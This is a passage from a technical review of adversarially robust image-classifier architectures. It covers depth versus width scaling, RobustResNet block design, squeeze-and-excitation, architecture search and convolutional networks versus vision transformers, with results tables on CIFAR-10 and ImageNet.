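About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels. Fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which such a function has nearly the same value at almost every input. The probability that it matches the noise in n labels is therefore tiny, around e^(−nd/L²).
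2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
3. For even one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WRN-28-10 has far fewer parameters than that, and a WRN-70-16 has more. This comparison is only suggestive, because natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, CIFAR-10 has little label noise, and the theorem doesn't specify the constants. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution. The condition depends on the number of parameters, not how they are arranged, so it doesn't help in choosing between depth and width.

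Fitting the training images is not the main difficulty for networks of the usual size, since Yang and colleagues found a large robust generalization gap.

### Enlarging networks on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues made their ResNet-50 with SiLU deeper or wider, or enlarged the input images from 224 to 380 pixels on each side. They kept the one-step training attack and tested with PGD-200 at 4/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD-200 |
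|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| Twice as deep (ResNet-101) | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| Three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Twice as wide (ResNeXt-50-32x4d) | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| Four times as wide (ResNeXt-50-32x8d) | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| Larger images | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Three times as deep, four times as wide, larger images | 78.2% | 51.2% |

Together, the three changes in the last row added 8.9 points of robust accuracy, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (8.3 points). The "twice as wide" network gained almost no robustness, but it is a poor test of width because it splits its convolutions into groups and has about as many parameters as ResNet-50. The benefit of larger images surprised Xie and colleagues, since an attacker can alter more pixels in a larger image. They suggested that the stronger training attack and the network's greater capacity outweigh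 the attacker's advantage.

They also trained EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks. Its designers had used automated search, with normal training, to decide how depth, width and image size should grow together. From the small B0 to the large B7, clean accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.8% and robust accuracy from 37.6% to 57.0%. The even larger EfficientNet-L1 reached 80.5% and 58.0%, and an adjusted training recipe raised these figures to 82.2% and 58.6%.

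With normal training, EfficientNet-L1 had 84.1% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered this by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50. The difference remains relative to each network's error rate under normal training, which rose by about 31% for ResNet-50 and about 12% for EfficientNet-L1.

Size may not explain all of the difference. The adjusted recipe for EfficientNet-L1 included dropout, stronger augmentation, weight averaging, early stopping and twice as many epochs, while the basic recipe for ResNet-50 used only weight decay. The 7.1 points for ResNet-50 also include the effect of switching from ReLU to SiLU. Training ResNet-50 both ways with the longer recipe would show how much of the difference comes from size.

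### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer WRNs of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, three times per setting, and tested them with PGD-20. They measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose prediction, right or wrong, stays the same under attack.

| Width factor | TRADES β | Clean | Stability | PGD-20 |
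|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At β = 6, a common choice, the wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. The best β increased with width. When each network used its best β, all three had a stability of about 72%, and the widest had higher clean and robust accuracy than the middle one. Comparing widths at a single β therefore favours the narrower network.

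The size of this effect depends on the attack. At β = 6, the width-10 network was less robust than the width-5 network only under PGD. It was more robust by 0.9 points under a margin-loss attack, and also more robust under FAB and Square Attack, two components of AutoAttack. Raising β to 18 increased the width-10 network's robustness by 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and 0.6 under the margin-loss attack.

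Tuning β on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues' Width Adjusted Regularization tunes it on a thin network and records the ratio of the clean loss to the robustness penalty at the end of training. While a wider network trains, the method raises β whenever its ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it whenever the ratio is above. For a WRN-34-10 this took 50 GPU-hours, including the work on the thin network, while trying six values of β took 192. The resulting β was about 16, and the network reached 54.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES model of the same architecture.

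Wu and colleagues also looked for a theoretical reason by analyzing a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of width m whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), and concluded that wider networks are naturally less stable. But an upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient does not. This bound also grows just as fast with depth as with width, so it is no reason to prefer either. Their measurements are better evidence that wider networks are less stable, since the largest gradients during training were larger in wider networks.

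These findings are compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem because the theorem limits how smooth a network of a given size can be, while Wu and colleagues measured how smooth networks become when trained with a fixed β.

### Depth against width

Gowal and colleagues compared a deeper network, WRN-46-15, with a wider one, WRN-28-20. Both have roughly 146 million parameters and took about five hours to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 points with extra images. These differences are about three times and nearly twice the standard deviation expected between two single runs. However, using the same training recipe for both may have held back the wider network, because Wu and colleagues found that wide networks also need more regularisation in plain adversarial training.

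Huang and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale. Of the more than 1,200 networks they trained, 343 differed only in the number of blocks in each part of the network, and 512 only in the number of channels. The rank correlation with robust accuracy (Kendall's τ) was 0.56 for total depth and 0.22 for total width. They called neither correlation substantial, but these values mean that the deeper of two networks was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider in 61%. Total depth was therefore a moderately good guide to robustness, while total width was a poor one.

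Robust accuracy also varied widely among networks with the same FLOPs, depending on where their blocks and channels were. A wide residual network (WRN) has three groups of blocks, called stages. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature maps (the grids of numbers passed between layers) and doubles the number of channels. The last stage of a standard WRN therefore has about three-quarters of the parameters but a third of the FLOPs.

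Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that shrinking the last stage can improve robustness. Their redesigned network, WRN-34-R, has about as many parameters as a standard WRN-34-12. When both were trained with TRADES, WRN-34-R had 53.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and WRN-34-12 had 52.0%. But moving parameters out of the last stage increases computation, and WRN-34-R needs twice as many FLOPs as WRN-34-12. Its lead over WRN-46-14, which needs about as many FLOPs but has about twice as many parameters, was only 0.6 points.

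In the experiments of 2022, too, the most robust networks had a small last stage. Huang and colleagues averaged the best layouts and arrived at these proportions:

- blocks in the three stages in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1;
- width factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1;
- total blocks to total width factors in the ratio 7 : 3.

They found the last ratio by varying the split between depth and width at a fixed number of FLOPs. Robust accuracy rose until depth made up about 70% of the sum of depth and width, then fell rapidly. A standard WRN-28-10 has twelve blocks and three width factors of 10, so its depth share is 12/(12 + 30), or 29%. The smallest network that follows the new rule, WRN-A1, has 35 blocks and width factors of 5, 7 and 3. It was more robust than WRN-70-16 with about a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the FLOPs.

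Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would also work for ImageNet networks, which usually have four stages. For each stage except the last, they divided the number of channels W by the number of blocks D, and then averaged the results:

width-depth ratio = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, for stages i = 1 to n − 1

One study randomly sampled networks with three to six stages and trained them on ImageNet with a fast, one-step method. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the width-to-depth ratio rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. At every attack budget, the most robust tenth of the networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, whereas ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32.

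The two groups worked with different datasets, training attacks and formulas, but their rules agree closely. Applying both formulas to the same networks gives:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels in the first two stages | Depth share | Width-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 4, 4, 4 | 320, 640 | 17% | 120 |
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 160, 320 | 29% | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 7, 7, 7 | 240, 480 | 32% | 51 |
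| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 256, 512 | 41% | 35 |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224 | 70% | 11 |
| WRN-A4 | 27, 28, 13 | 160, 448 | 69% | 11 |

The networks of Huang and colleagues fall in the middle of the range that Peng and colleagues recommend, and the standard WRNs are far too wide by either rule. Gowal and colleagues' result also fits, since their deeper network was closer to the recommended range. This is good evidence for making standard networks deeper and narrower, although nobody has proven why it works. The main practical drawback is speed, because blocks have to run one after another. A network with 35 blocks may be slower than one with 12, even if both need the same number of FLOPs.

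### The blocks of RobustResNet

Huang and colleagues also redesigned the residual block. They started with the basic block of WRNs, which has two 3×3 convolutions, and tested these changes:

- Pre-activation puts normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it.
- A bottleneck block uses a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then a 3×3 convolution, then another 1×1 convolution to restore the channels.
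- Aggregated convolution splits the channels of the 3×3 convolution into parallel groups, here four.
- Hierarchical convolution splits them into a chain of groups, here eight, and passes the output of each group on to the next. Later groups therefore combine information from a larger area of the image.
- Residual squeeze-and-excitation (SE) strengthens some channels relative to others, depending on the image.

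Pre-activation substantially improved the robustness of the basic block but only slightly affected large networks with bottleneck blocks. Standard WRNs already use it, so the baseline in the following comparison includes it. The other changes are cumulative, and every network has about the size and FLOPs of a WRN-70-16. CW-40 is a 40-step attack with a margin loss.

| Block | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, CW-40 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100, CW-40 |
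|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with pre-activation | 85.5% | 54.5% | 56.9% | 27.2% |
| Bottleneck, with pre-activation | 85.5% | 55.1% | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| + aggregated convolution | 85.5% | 55.5% | 59.3% | 28.8% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 29.7% |
| + residual SE | 86.6% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 29.9% |

Hierarchical convolution made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, adding 1.4 points of robust accuracy and 0.8 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the bottleneck block helped most. The gain from aggregated convolution was small on both datasets and could be due to the random seed. On CIFAR-100, it slightly lowered accuracy under PGD-20.

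The effects of some of these changes depend on the other changes or on the size of the network. Aggregated convolution made the basic block less robust. The basic block was better than the bottleneck in small networks, so a network for limited hardware may need a different choice. Huang and colleagues added the changes in a single order, so the table can't show what each would contribute alone.

The RobustResNets combine the full block with the 7 : 3 rule. Huang and colleagues compared them with standard WRNs of similar FLOPs on CIFAR-10, using TRADES and three seeds per network:

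| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 85.80% | 55.49% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 million | 19.9 billion | 86.79% | 55.84% |
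| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% |

At the largest size, the RobustResNet design raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.6, so the gain in robustness didn't come from giving up clean accuracy. Redesigning the network also helped more than enlarging it. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 increased computation more than sevenfold but added only 1.1 points of robust accuracy. The smallest RobustResNet beat the largest WRN by 1.6 points.

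The training recipe probably exaggerates the advantage. All these networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, which was too low for the wider network in Pang and colleagues' TRADES experiments, so tuning might have helped the large WRNs more. With a longer recipe that included weight averaging and stronger augmentation, Huang and colleagues reported 59.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for RobustResNet-A1 and 61.1% for A4, compared with published results of 57.5% for WRN-28-10 and 60.1% for WRN-70-16. The lead at the largest size was only 1.0 point, although RobustResNet-A4 has little more than half the parameters of WRN-70-16.

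### The conflict over squeeze-and-excitation

An SE unit averages each channel over the whole image to get a vector z with C values, one for each channel. Two small layers turn this vector into a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every channel:

s = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

The first layer reduces C values to C/r, and the second expands them back to C. A large reduction ratio r means the unit has fewer parameters and needs less computation, but it also has less capacity. The network then multiplies each channel by its s. In normal training, SE usually improves accuracy.

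In adversarial training, Huang and colleagues found that plain SE with r = 16 lowered the clean accuracy of a large bottleneck network from 85.5% to 84.6% and its accuracy under CW-40 from 55.1% to 54.5%. They suspected that SE suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly. Their residual SE adds the unit's input to its output, so it multiplies each channel by 1 + s instead of s. This multiplier lies between 1 and 2, so the unit can't switch a channel off. Residual SE reached 56.0% under CW-40 with r = 16 and 56.1% with r = 64.

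They also tried plain SE in three other positions and wrote that every variant reduced robustness. In their appendix, however, placing the SE unit before the block's convolutions lowered accuracy by 0.2 points under PGD-20 but raised it by 0.3 under CW-40, and clean accuracy also rose.

On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found a clear benefit from plain SE. With r = 4, it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 from 56.1% to 57.8% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.6% to 32.6%. They attributed the conflict to the reduction ratio, since Huang and colleagues had used plain SE only with r = 16. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with different values of r:

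| Reduction ratio | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No SE | 83.82% | 48.38% |
| 2 | 86.95% | 49.14% |
| 4 | 86.75% | 49.13% |
| 8 | 86.48% | 49.11% |
| 16 | 84.97% | 48.89% |
| 32 | 83.61% | 48.20% |
| 64 | 82.90% | 47.44% |

SE helped less as the reduction ratio r increased, but it still improved both accuracies at r = 16, so the ratio alone can't explain why Huang and colleagues saw harm at that value. The unit's position alone can't explain it either, because Peng and colleagues put theirs directly after the 3×3 convolution in ResNet-50, and Huang and colleagues lost 0.3 points under CW-40 with the unit in the same position.

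The network in Huang and colleagues' test also had about ten times as many parameters as the WRN-22-10, used bottleneck instead of basic blocks, and was trained with TRADES instead of the plain loss. The effects near r = 16 are only about half a point in either direction, so part of the conflict may be chance. Training plain and residual SE in the same network, at r = 4 and r = 16 and with several seeds, would compare them directly. Until then, plain SE with r = 4 is reasonable on ImageNet, and residual SE is safer in large networks on CIFAR.

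### A more robust ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues combined SE with SiLU, set the depth and width by their ratio, and redesigned the stem. The stem is the first few layers, which shrink the image before the residual blocks. In ResNet-50, it halves the image's height and width twice. Many transformers and some newer convolutional networks instead cut the image into separate 4×4 patches.

Separate patches were a poor choice for robustness, with an accuracy of 31.7% under PGD-10. Accuracy rose steadily as the patches overlapped more, reaching 33.2% when each patch was shifted by one pixel from the next. A conventional stem that left the second halving of resolution to the first residual block did about as well, at 33.1%. Peng and colleagues chose this stem and widened it from 64 to 96 channels, which added almost no parameters.

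They applied the changes one after another, with one-step training on ImageNet and three training runs per row:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 25.8 million | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 25.9 million | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + SE | 26.2 million | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 26.2 million | 62.02% | 39.65% |

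Rearranging depth and width and changing the activation function each increased robustness by about 3.2 points. The new stem added only 1.0 point at this stage, although its two parts had added 2.5 and 1.5 points when Peng and colleagues tested them separately on the original network. The benefits of these changes therefore overlap.

Some recent networks simplify each block by using one activation function instead of three. In ResNet-50, this change lowered accuracy under PGD-10 to 24.8%, averaged over the three possible positions of the remaining activation function.

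The full design also worked with multi-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1% and its clean accuracy from 63.9% to 70.2%. A standard WRN-101-2, with nearly five times as many parameters, reached 42.0% under AutoAttack. However, Peng and colleagues matched the networks by parameter count. Moving parameters to earlier stages can increase the FLOPs, as it did in WRN-34-R, so the gain at equal computation may be smaller.

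The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller and less consistent. For a WRN-28-10, the changes added 3.5 points under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training but only 0.3 with TRADES. RobustResNet-A1, at similar FLOPs, beat the same baseline by 2.8 points with TRADES. The activation function may be one reason for the difference between the two TRADES results. Peng and colleagues used SiLU, while Huang and colleagues kept ReLU, which had done at least as well as SiLU under their basic TRADES recipe.

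For CIFAR-sized images, RobustResNet-A1 is therefore the better starting point. If implementing its block is too much work, rearranging a standard WRN to the 2 : 2 : 1 and 7 : 3 proportions should bring much of the benefit. For ImageNet, the modified ResNet-50 is a stronger baseline than the original, and its depths and widths are the first changes to copy.

### Automated search

Architecture search replaces the designer with an algorithm that proposes many networks, estimates how good each one is, and keeps the best. Three well-known examples search for a small module, or cell, which the final network repeats many times. RobNet (2020) searched over the operations and connections within the cell. AdvRush (2021) added a preference for networks whose loss changes smoothly with the input. RACL (2020) is a third method of this type. Huang and colleagues trained the resulting networks with TRADES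 on CIFAR-10, at about 5 billion FLOPs each:

| Network | Design | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | Search | 84.57% | 47.48% |
| RACL | Search | 83.91% | 51.37% |
| WRN-28-10 | By hand | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| AdvRush | Search | 84.95% | 52.90% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | By hand | 85.46% | 54.42% |

Of the three searched networks, only AdvRush beat the ordinary WRN-28-10, and RobustResNet-A1 beat all three with fewer parameters. The comparison is not entirely fair to architecture search, because these searches optimised only the cell and used conventional depths and widths, while much of RobustResNet's advantage comes from depth and width. Even WRN-A1, which uses the basic block, was about as robust as WRN-34-R, which beat AdvRush by 1.5 points under CW-40.

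*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used a less constrained search. Its evolutionary algorithm could vary the number of layers, their connections, the number of channels and the choice between ReLU and SiLU. It started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search for clean accuracy, and repeatedly made small random changes. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates on CIFAR-10.

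Adversarial training of every candidate would have been very expensive. Valentim and colleagues also wanted to find architectures that resist attacks without it, so they trained the candidates normally for at most 30 minutes. They then scored each one by

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A)

Here C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under FGSM, the one-step attack. The parameter β is set to 4, which gives clean accuracy much more weight. This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES.

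After longer normal training, the winning network resisted FGSM better than NSGA-Net (44.8% against 38.0% of all test images), but both networks' robust accuracy was close to zero under PGD-20. The search had found resistance to a weak attack. After adversarial training, the winning network had 34.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack over all test images, below NSGA-Net's roughly 40%, although NSGA-Net has only an eighth of the parameters. The paper's abstract gives 40% for the winning network, but that figure excludes images that it misclassified without any attack.

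Valentim and colleagues suggested that their training recipe suited the smaller network better. This is plausible because they used a weight decay of only 0.0001 and a 200-epoch schedule like the one that led to severe robust overfitting in Rice and colleagues' experiments. The new network was also about ten points more robust than NSGA-Net to ℓ2 attacks, which neither the search nor the training had used. But on the standard ℓ∞ test, it did worse than the network the search started from. A search for architectures to use with adversarial training should at least retrain the leading candidates adversarially and compare them under a strong attack before choosing one.

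## Choosing between convolutional networks and vision transformers

Early studies found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they often compared a large transformer with a small convolutional network or trained the two differently. When later studies matched size, activation function and training more closely, most of the difference in robust accuracy disappeared. Transformers kept some advantage against types of attack not used in training.

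### How the families differ

A small vision transformer, ViT-S, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each patch into a vector. In an attention layer, each patch i computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from its vector. Its output is a weighted sum over all patches:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image, so an attacker who alters one patch can change both its content and its influence on every other patch. A convolution has the same weights for every image and covers only a few neighbouring positions, so a local change needs several layers to spread. This built-in locality also spares the network from having to learn that nearby pixels belong together. Transformers have to learn it from data, so they usually need more images or heavier augmentation.

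Other differences have little to do with attention. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, adopted many features of transformers and so helps to separate them:

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | overlapping convolution | separate 4×4 patches | separate 16×16 patches |
| Mixing of positions | 3×3 convolutions | 7×7 convolutions, one per channel | attention |
| Resolution inside the network | falls in stages | falls in stages | constant |
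| Normalisation | batch | layer | layer |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU | GELU |
| Usual augmentation | light | heavy | heavy |

Normalisation could matter under attack because batch normalisation stores averages from the training batches and uses them at test time. In plain adversarial training, those batches contain attacked images, so the averages fit clean images slightly less well. Layer normalisation avoids this mismatch because it uses only the values of the current image.

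### Matching size and activation function

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S (22 million), which has the ViT-S architecture and a training recipe that works without extra data. After normal training, their clean accuracy was almost identical (76.9% and 76.8%). Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack.

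Bai and colleagues found that neither ResNet-50 nor DeiT-S trained as well with the other's recipe. With ResNet-50's optimiser and light augmentation, DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of accuracy under PGD-100. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and became unstable with heavy augmentation, which distorts images strongly and blends pairs of them. DeiT-S also had trouble with heavy augmentation, reaching only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5 when it was applied at full strength from the start. Increasing the strength gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to 44%.

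The networks therefore kept their own optimisers and augmentation, but ResNet-50 could adopt the transformer's activation function:

| Network | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared. One-step training probably exaggerated the effect of the activation function, as it may have in Xie and colleagues' experiments. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists a ReLU ResNet-50 that was trained with three attack steps and reached 33.2%, only 2.4 points below the GELU network on the same images.

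Singh and colleagues also tested Bai and colleagues' networks against two attacks not used in their training. One was an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, about a third of the ℓ2 distance from changing every colour value by 4/255. The other was an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, here to 75. The transformer had 41.4% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 21.8% under the ℓ1 attack. ResNet-50 with GELU had only 18.2% and 3.9%, although the two networks were almost equally robust to the ℓ∞ attack.

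Bai and colleagues also found that normally trained transformers were still more accurate than convolutional networks on images unlike the training set. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, DeiT-S had 12.2% accuracy and the best ResNet-50 had 6.3%. They attributed this difference to attention. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) found no clear winner when the convolutional network was ConvNeXt.

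In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built convolutional networks that matched transformers on such images without any attention. They cut the image into patches, enlarged the filters, and removed some activation and normalisation layers. These changes do not reliably improve resistance to attacks, since Peng and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 became less robust with fewer activation functions.

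### A lighter recipe for transformers

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) suspected that the usual training recipe for transformers was unsuitable for adversarial training. They worked mainly with XCiT, a hybrid that uses attention between channels and some convolutions. With the usual recipe, XCiT-S12's accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet was 28.7%, well below that of the GELU ResNet-50.

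To find a better recipe, they trained a very small XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes with all sixteen combinations of four heavy augmentations. Using none of them gave 39.2% accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack and 66.8% clean accuracy. Using all four gave 35.4% and 56.6%. They then applied their changes to XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, one after another:

| Recipe | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
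| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + budget ε rising from zero over ten epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation accounted for most of the gain. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that attacked images are already hard enough to learn, so heavy augmentation uses up capacity without an equal benefit. The few-step attacks used in training also worked better against the network trained with the light recipe, so it learned from stronger adversarial examples.

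These experiments also include normal training with the light recipe, so they provide a rare measure of how much clean accuracy each type of network loses under adversarial training. PoolFormer, the fourth network, has a transformer's layout but mixes patches by averaging.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss (points) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
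| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 77.70% | 71.64% | 6.1 | 44.44% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 78.96% | 72.34% | 6.6 | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 73.38% | 66.80% | 6.6 | 37.90% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 million | 75.74% | 66.16% | 9.6 | 34.72% |

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt, XCiT and DeiT by about 8 points each, compared with normal training with heavy augmentation, which suits normal training better. The choice between convolution and attention therefore had little effect on this loss. ConvNeXt-T was the most robust network, although Debenedetti and colleagues had developed the training recipe for a transformer-like network.

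XCiT-L12, the largest XCiT, also shows a danger of one-step training. After one-step training, it beat the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 but did worse under the first attack in AutoAttack. Two-step training raised XCiT-L12's accuracy under the full AutoAttack from 43.8% to 47.6%, above XCiT-M12's 45.2%.

### Starting from a normally trained network

Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can help after all if adversarial training starts from a network that already classifies clean images well. They used weights from normal training on the same ImageNet images, so the network saw no additional data. They compared ViT-S, ConvNeXt-T and an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps a constant resolution like ViT-S but uses convolutions instead of attention. They trained each with its original patch stem and with a convolutional one, using two attack steps. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack:

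| Network | Random start, light augmentation | Pretrained, light | Pretrained, heavy | Pretrained, heavy, 300 epochs instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
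| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pretraining helped every network, and it helped ViT-S more than ConvNeXt-T. Longer training from a random start would probably recover part of the gain, since Debenedetti and colleagues reached 44.4% that way with a ConvNeXt-T in 110 epochs. But pretraining also saved computation, as Singh and colleagues' pretrained ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% with about two-thirds as much adversarial training. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, made almost no further difference.

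Heavy augmentation added about five points to ConvNeXt-T in 50 epochs but nothing to ViT-S. ViT-S gained more from longer training, which added four to five points. With the convolutional stem, it trailed ConvNeXt-T by 3.5 points after 50 epochs but by 1.4 after 300, so a comparison based on short training favours ConvNeXt.

Mo and colleagues (2022) studied pretraining, augmentation and training length on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. According to Singh and colleagues, Mo's group also found that pretraining helped and that a larger pretraining dataset brought no extra benefit, but concluded that longer training did not improve robustness. In the ImageNet results, longer training did improve robustness for all three architectures.

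The best weight decay also depends on the rest of the recipe, so copying a single setting from one recipe into another is risky. Raising weight decay to 0.5 added three points to Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S12. In Singh and colleagues' recipe, the same value lowered robust accuracy from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S and from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T, both with convolutional stems. Such strong weight decay may have done harm because the recipe's heavy augmentation already regularises the network.

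### Replacing the patch stem

Patch size affects how accurate vision transformers are under attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet networks with a budget of 2/255, including vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. For ViT-Small, accuracy under PGD-20 at that budget was 36.0% with the smaller patches and 26.4% with the larger ones, and clean accuracy also fell by more than nine points. ViT-Base lost about as much. The drop could come from the coarser patches, or from the transformer having only a quarter as many vectors to process.

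A convolutional stem reduces the image gradually instead of cutting it up in one step. For ViT-S, Singh and colleagues used four 3×3 convolutions, each of which halves the height and width and is followed by layer normalisation and GELU. ConvNeXt-T needed only two because its original patches are smaller. The new stem increased computation by 8% in ViT-S and 3% in ConvNeXt-T. After 300 epochs, the results were:

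| Network | Stem | Clean | ℓ∞ (as in training) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | convolutions | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutions | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

With a convolutional stem, ViT-S gained 4.1 points of robust accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy, while ConvNeXt-T gained less than a point of either. Against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, both gained 9.6 to 12.9 points. The networks with convolutional stems had received some additional normal training, but this can't explain the whole effect, because the stem also raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2% without any pretraining.

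The convolutional stem helped larger networks less. After 50 epochs, it had added 2.6 points of ℓ∞ accuracy to ViT-B, which has 87 million parameters, and almost nothing to ConvNeXt-B. ViT-B also lost 1.9 points under the ℓ1 attack. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps so much against attacks not used in training, but the size of the first filter seems to play a part. When they gave ConvNeXt-T a new stem without first retraining it normally, shrinking that filter from 7×7 to 3×3 raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 38.8% to 47.8% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.4 points.

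### ViT and ConvNeXt at the same size

With convolutional stems and the same recipe, ConvNeXt was more robust to the ℓ∞ attack at every size:

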